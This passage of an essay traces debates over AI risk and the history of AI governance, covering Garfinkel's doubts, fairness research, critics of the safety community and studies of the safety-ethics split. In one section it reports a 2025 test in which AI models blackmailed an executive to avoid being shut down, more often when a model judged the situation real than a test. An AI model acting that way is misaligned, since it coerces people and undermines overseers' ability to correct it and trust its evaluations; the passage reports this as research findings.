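Garfinkel did not conclude that people should leave the field. No other way of improving the long-run future had a decisive argument behind it either, though he thought one could at least put a rough lower bound on the risk from nuclear war. Nuclear war has nearly happened before, and he found it hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover from it. If the chance of a nuclear war this century were 20%, for example, the chance of a permanent collapse would be at least 0.2%. Nobody could make a similar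 estimate for AI from past events.

But plausible ways to affect the distant future are rare, and he thought probably fewer than 100 people in the world were working on this one. By 2020 he thought it would be great if about one in five people working full-time on the long-run future focused on AI, but he guessed the real share was more than half.

*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply on the forum LessWrong, defended acting on guesses, arguing that the size of a possible effect can make up for uncertainty about its direction. For example, if a project has a 51% chance of improving the future by 1,000 units and a 49% chance of making it worse by the same amount, its expected value is 20 units, twice that of a project certain to do 10 units of good.

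However, this calculation depends on guessing the chances correctly. If they are the other way round, the expected value is minus 20, and high stakes make a wrong guess more harmful. High stakes are a much better argument for doing research first. If the chances are even, going ahead at once has an expected value of zero. If researchers could first find out which result to expect, people would go ahead only when it was good, and the expected value would be 500 units. No real study is that reliable, but even a modest improvement on a coin toss is valuable when the stakes are this high. This supports the field's early preference for trying to clarify questions more than it supports any particular policy.

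A commenter on the reply argued that the case for concern does not depend on any one route to catastrophe, because there are many separate ones. Five unrelated routes with a 2% chance each would add up to a risk of nearly 10%. In practice the routes are related, because most of them require AI to become extremely capable and people to fail to control or govern it. It is also hard to distinguish someone who always has another route to offer from someone who keeps changing their justification. The best protection against this is to write down each argument and what would count against it.

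Good critics could have helped, but both sides agreed there were hardly any. Sceptical AI researchers rarely thought the arguments worth a detailed answer. One reader asked when a lack of informed criticism should count as evidence that a position is right, and another answered that it depends on how many people have cared enough to check. Everyone uses arithmetic, so someone would have noticed if two and two did not make four, but few people had studied the case for AI risk closely.

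### What later evidence changed

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 has nearly removed one doubt about the field, that powerful AI might be too far away to matter. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel found that unconvincing even in 2018, because nobody could be confident about when powerful AI would arrive. It is far less convincing now that AI systems write much of the world's new software and have solved famous problems in mathematics.

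Garfinkel's doubts that AI would advance in a single sudden leap have held up well so far, because AI has improved over several years through many models from competing companies. AI that does AI research could still speed up progress sharply.

He was also right that machines could learn what people want without a precise definition. A reader commenting on his talk suggested that a capable system might follow an instruction to do what its makers meant. Four years later, someone pointed out in the same discussion that Anthropic was doing something similar. The company asked its chatbot to rewrite its own answers to be more ethical, then trained it on the results. Today's models usually understand a loosely worded request, though a system can understand what people want and still do something else.

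Garfinkel expected people to see mild cases of AI deception before disastrous ones, and they have. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional office, where each model could read the staff's email. When the models discovered that an executive planned to shut them down, many threatened to reveal his affair. The researchers had deliberately left them few other options, so the test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it does show that methods meant to teach a model human preferences can produce one that will blackmail someone, so Garfinkel's confidence in such methods looks too high.

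One of Anthropic's own models also made the threat far more often when it concluded the situation was real than when it thought it was in a test. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, developers may miss some of the warnings Garfinkel was counting on. Developers may also see a warning and carry on because a competitor is close behind, much as Uber's engineers did with the brake.

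None of this shows that people working today can choose what the world will be like in several centuries. Nobody has found a way to test whether they can, and Garfinkel thought it least likely when progress is gradual and many rivals are making it. This doubt matters less than it did in 2018, though, because a catastrophe within the next few decades would harm people who are already alive. Preventing one requires only influence over the near term, like the influence the Englishman of 1780 had over the mills of his time.

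## Who else was building AI governance, and how do critics tell the story?

In 2016 many people outside Oxford and Yale were already working on the rules and institutions that shape AI, although few of them called their work "AI governance". Lawyers were designing liability rules, computer scientists were measuring bias, and officials in Washington were holding workshops. Some of these people later became critics of the Oxford group and its allies.

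### Lawyers

Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer in Oregon, published "Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems" in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in spring 2016. He thought AI would be hard to regulate because people can develop it without large buildings or rare materials, in several countries at once, from components that strangers wrote for other purposes. He proposed an American agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, which would give companies a financial reason to seek certification.

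A year later, Carrick Flynn listed strict liability among the measures that strategists could not yet judge. Scherer had already designed a version of it, and he too had considered the risk that people might lose control of AI altogether.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, helped start an annual conference on robots and the law in 2012. His *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a roadmap from 2017, set out questions about justice, the use of force, safety certification, privacy, taxation and the displacement of labour. It came out a year before Dafoe's agenda and covered some of the same topics. But Calo did not think AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and he warned that focusing too much on that possibility could distract policymakers from harms that were already happening.

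### Researchers on fairness

Computer scientists had held workshops on fairness since 2014. Their central problem was that a program can treat groups unequally even if nobody intends it to. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In one Florida county, the program had given a higher-risk label to 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but to 23% of the white ones. The company that sold the program replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups.

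Several researchers soon proved that both could be right. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 100 people, a program labels 80% of future offenders high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People with a high-risk label | 50 | 20 |
| Correct labels | 40 | 16 |
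| Wrong labels | 10 | 4 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these with a wrong label | 20% | 5% |

The label means the same thing in both groups, but a person in Group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get it as one in Group B. Engineers cannot make all of these measures equal across the groups unless the program is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, so someone has to make a political choice about which kind of fairness matters most.

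Researchers in the field also conducted audits. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The same year, the fairness workshops grew into a full conference.

### New institutes and an industry forum

Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google organised a symposium called AI Now in New York in July 2016, with the White House. They wanted to know how AI already in use, or soon to be, would affect health care, work and inequality. Their first report appeared that year, and the AI Now Institute opened at New York University in 2017. That autumn the institute called on public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems, whose decisions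 outsiders cannot examine. In 2018 it designed a procedure for agencies to assess an algorithm's likely effects and let the public comment before adopting it.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. They wanted to agree on good practice among companies, and the partnership soon admitted charities and academics too. In 2019 it listed ten requirements for the risk-assessment programs used by courts and found that existing programs largely failed to meet them. It also built a public database of accidents involving AI. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership was changing what its member companies did.

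The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million. That averages £1 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million that Farquhar counted for all work on AI strategy in 2016. Stephen Cave directed the centre, whose researchers studied both current and far more advanced AI.

### Two governments

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, after a series of public workshops. The report mainly addressed how the government could encourage useful AI while keeping it safe and fair. Its 23 recommendations covered subjects including self-driving cars, training for civil servants and autonomous weapons. It also considered superintelligence and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. According to the report, the best way to prepare for distant risks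 was to address security, privacy and safety problems in existing systems and fund some long-term research.

China's State Council treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth and national strength in its July 2017 plan. The plan aimed for China's core AI industry to produce 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year by 2030. It also called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment methods by 2025. China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023.

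These examples show that the study of AI governance did not begin with a few people at Oxford and Yale. Dafoe and his colleagues were still unusual in treating machines that outperform people at nearly everything as a problem for political science, and in trying to make a full-time profession of studying it. But researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were doing similar work.

### Present harms and extreme risks

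People who study present harms and people who study extreme future risks have quarrelled since these institutions began. In October, Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many AI researchers disliked the attention superintelligence was getting. Crawford had called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

One argument for putting present harms first is that the victims already exist, so researchers can measure what happened to them, and a court or company can try a remedy and see if it works. Another is fairness, because the people harmed by existing systems often have the least say in how companies build those systems. If they must wait until experts have dealt with a hypothetical catastrophe, they may wait forever. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large companies were reportedly investing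 in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse on existing products.

People who put extreme risks first answer that a catastrophe could affect everyone and might be impossible to undo. Courts and regulators usually learn from injuries, which they couldn't do if no one survived. Preparation may also take years, so it has to start before the evidence is complete. In 2016 Crawford's side could reply that existing AI was nowhere near superintelligence, but that argument is much weaker now.

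*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes another complaint. Engineers sometimes object that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" in work on ethics may be right but gives a programmer nothing specific to change. This is unfair to the researchers who measured courtroom scores and face recognition, though it fits many of companies' published ethical principles.

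In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about the future crowds out concern about the present. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public's worries, but it doesn't settle the question for grants or a legislature's time, because a dollar or an hour spent on one problem is not available for another.

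### Attempts at a bridge

Several writers tried to reconcile the two sides. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists". He thought they should join forces against researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest without much thought for society.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people working on near-term and long-term concerns need each other's work. Today's policies, research directions and partnerships could shape what happens when AI is far more capable. An inspector who learns to audit a hiring program, for example, may later use the same legal powers on a more dangerous system. People who study present harms could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study long-term risks.

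The labels themselves were part of the trouble, according to Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre. They found that people who said "near-term" or "long-term" were mixing up four separate choices:

| Choice | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI | Much more advanced AI |
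| Impacts | Immediate effects | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative ones |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Only the very largest |

Separating the first two shows that a simple split leaves out the long-term effects of today's systems, which may last for generations, for instance by entrenching inequality or changing what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone described AI Now as focused on the immediate effects of current systems, GovAI as focused on the lasting effects of both current and advanced AI, and the Leverhulme Centre as covering a much wider range. They were interested in the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which both camps had neglected.

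Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels led people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to help.

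This clarifies the quarrel but doesn't end it, because two people can agree about all four scales and still want the same grant for different projects. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas took a more practical approach in *Bridging the gap*, which borrows from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", where people support the same measure for different reasons. One person might want to protect whistleblowers because companies hide biased products, and another because companies might hide a dangerous model.

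Some philosophers would remove the boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Work on bias and privacy would then belong to the field as much as work on superintelligence. They noted that many safety researchers and organisations talk about the field in ways that conflict with this definition.

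### How AI safety built its own institutions

The most detailed outside history of the safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors. They began it in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to longtermist causes. The paper describes effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk as a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines how this community produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

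In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the community's career advice into a technology company. There the student reads research on the community's forums and helps spread its ideas. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed added that the community has its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. Researchers post work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it because they think the problem is urgent.

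Insiders have conceded much of this. Garfinkel, for example, complained about the reliance on blog posts. Ahmed and colleagues are less convincing if they mean that the community thinks alike, because Muehlhauser found little agreement among its experienced members in 2021.

Ahmed made a more serious charge when Justin Hendrix asked her about the community's insularity in an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). She said that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Readers need to know who paid for research, as they do when a tobacco company pays for it. But Ahmed didn't say how many such posts there were, so we can't tell from the interview whether the practice was common.

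The critics also had trouble with peer review. The history appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and that contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative about the computing community. The special issue resembles what Ahmed describes, because people who felt unwelcome in the usual outlets set up a friendlier one, though that doesn't make the papers wrong.

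Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own system, safety researchers escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a remedy for the safety community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Researchers would have to publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that a stranger could check a claim without knowing who made it.

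### The argument about ideology

Gebru, who by then ran her own research institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in the same issue. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four hope that people will use technology to escape the limits of the human body or the Earth. Gebru and Torres argued that these ideas inspired the attempt to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argued that old prejudices about race, class and disability remain widespread among people who want AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid being held responsible for harm.

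Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg moved in these circles before founding DeepMind, and Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI. So some of the people who warned about superintelligence also helped start the race to build it. Hassabis's talk at FHI's 2011 conference and Altman's praise for *Superintelligence* support this part of the argument.

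Torres also thinks that without these ideologies we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI now. That is doubtful, because worry about powerful machines is decades older than effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

The claim about eugenics is harder to assess. Bostrom discussed selecting embryos for intelligence in *Superintelligence*, and his racist email of 1996 gave critics more reason for suspicion. But a defender can distinguish parents' choices from the forced sterilisation that eugenicists promoted, and the origins of an idea don't show what today's engineers believe. Torres acknowledged that many people at these companies reject the ideology or have never noticed how close they are to it. People also can't learn from this history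 whether an advanced system would be dangerous, because that depends on the system itself.

Gebru and Torres recommended building AI for defined tasks, because engineers can write a safety procedure for a system if they know its purpose. Burrell gave the example of a program that only diagnoses disease. This advice does not depend on the eugenics argument, and someone who fears superintelligence could accept it. Companies have instead built general-purpose models, which now do thousands of different jobs.

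### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Bordelon 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on an AI apocalypse at the expense of other problems, and that this would benefit large AI companies with ties to the same network.

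The fellowships came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon trained people with technical knowledge and found them posts for one or two years, because lawmakers had struggled to keep up with technology. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy initially granted Horizon $2.9 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle.

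The AI researcher Deborah Raji was one of the critics in Politico's story. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an account of that story in the conservative magazine The New American, relays her objection to licences for developers of advanced AI. She argued that only some companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would entrench the firms that were already dominant. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

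Levine's answer deals with direct control, but a donor can still shape debate by deciding which kinds of expert to pay for, without choosing the individuals. But evidence that someone paid for a fellow doesn't show what the fellow did. To show that, a reporter would need a bill or an amendment that changed because of the fellow's advice.

Some members of the network also don't fit the idea that it served the leading companies. A week later, Matsakis (2023) wrote in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some of the new groups linked to effective altruism wanted limits on developing advanced models. Those limits would have fallen mainly on the leading companies. Some effective altruists thought Politico had a point. In an online discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one reader wanted to talk about the strategy of working inside AI companies,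 and cited a claim that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause for fear of losing influence.

### Measuring the split

Two recent studies try to measure how separate the communities are. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They scored each of these by its share of safety keywords. By this measure, 45% were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics, and 9% were mixed.

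Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If the sides were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. A chain of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled.

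The 83.1% probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled people by the words in their papers, so an article about cyber attacks on AI systems pushes all its co-authors towards the safety label, and their labels tend to match. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between the labels and the shared papers.

It is also unclear how the study counted mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. By its definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Yet about 17% of the collaborations cross the divide, so the calculation must have assigned some mixed authors to one side or the other. Half the regular authors have used both vocabularies, so the network looks less divided than the headline figure suggests.

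Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two sides depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths from one side to the other. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels assigning authors to sides are shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network as a whole have many co-authors, and it has little to do with the divide.

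In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. One of them sorted every paper by the risks and remedies it discussed. Only the ethics papers dealt much with workplace surveillance, environmental harm or people's right to challenge a decision, and only the safety papers dealt much with AI that improves itself or systems that secretly cooperate. Both groups worried about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, missing data records, malicious use and weak governance, though often for different reasons. For example, when discussing freely downloadable models, ethics papers tended to focus on who is accountable and safety papers on how someone might misuse the models.

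The two sets of papers have grown more alike in language over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that part of the recent change may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write.

Their sorting of the papers probably exaggerates the overlap. They counted everything from two conferences as ethics, but one of them, the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, has always published work on extreme risks too. Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper there, so an article about bridging the divide, co-written by an FHI researcher, counts as ethics. The two studies can also both be right, since people may study the same problem for years without writing a paper together. Neither study counted citations, which would show more directly whether the two groups read each other's work.
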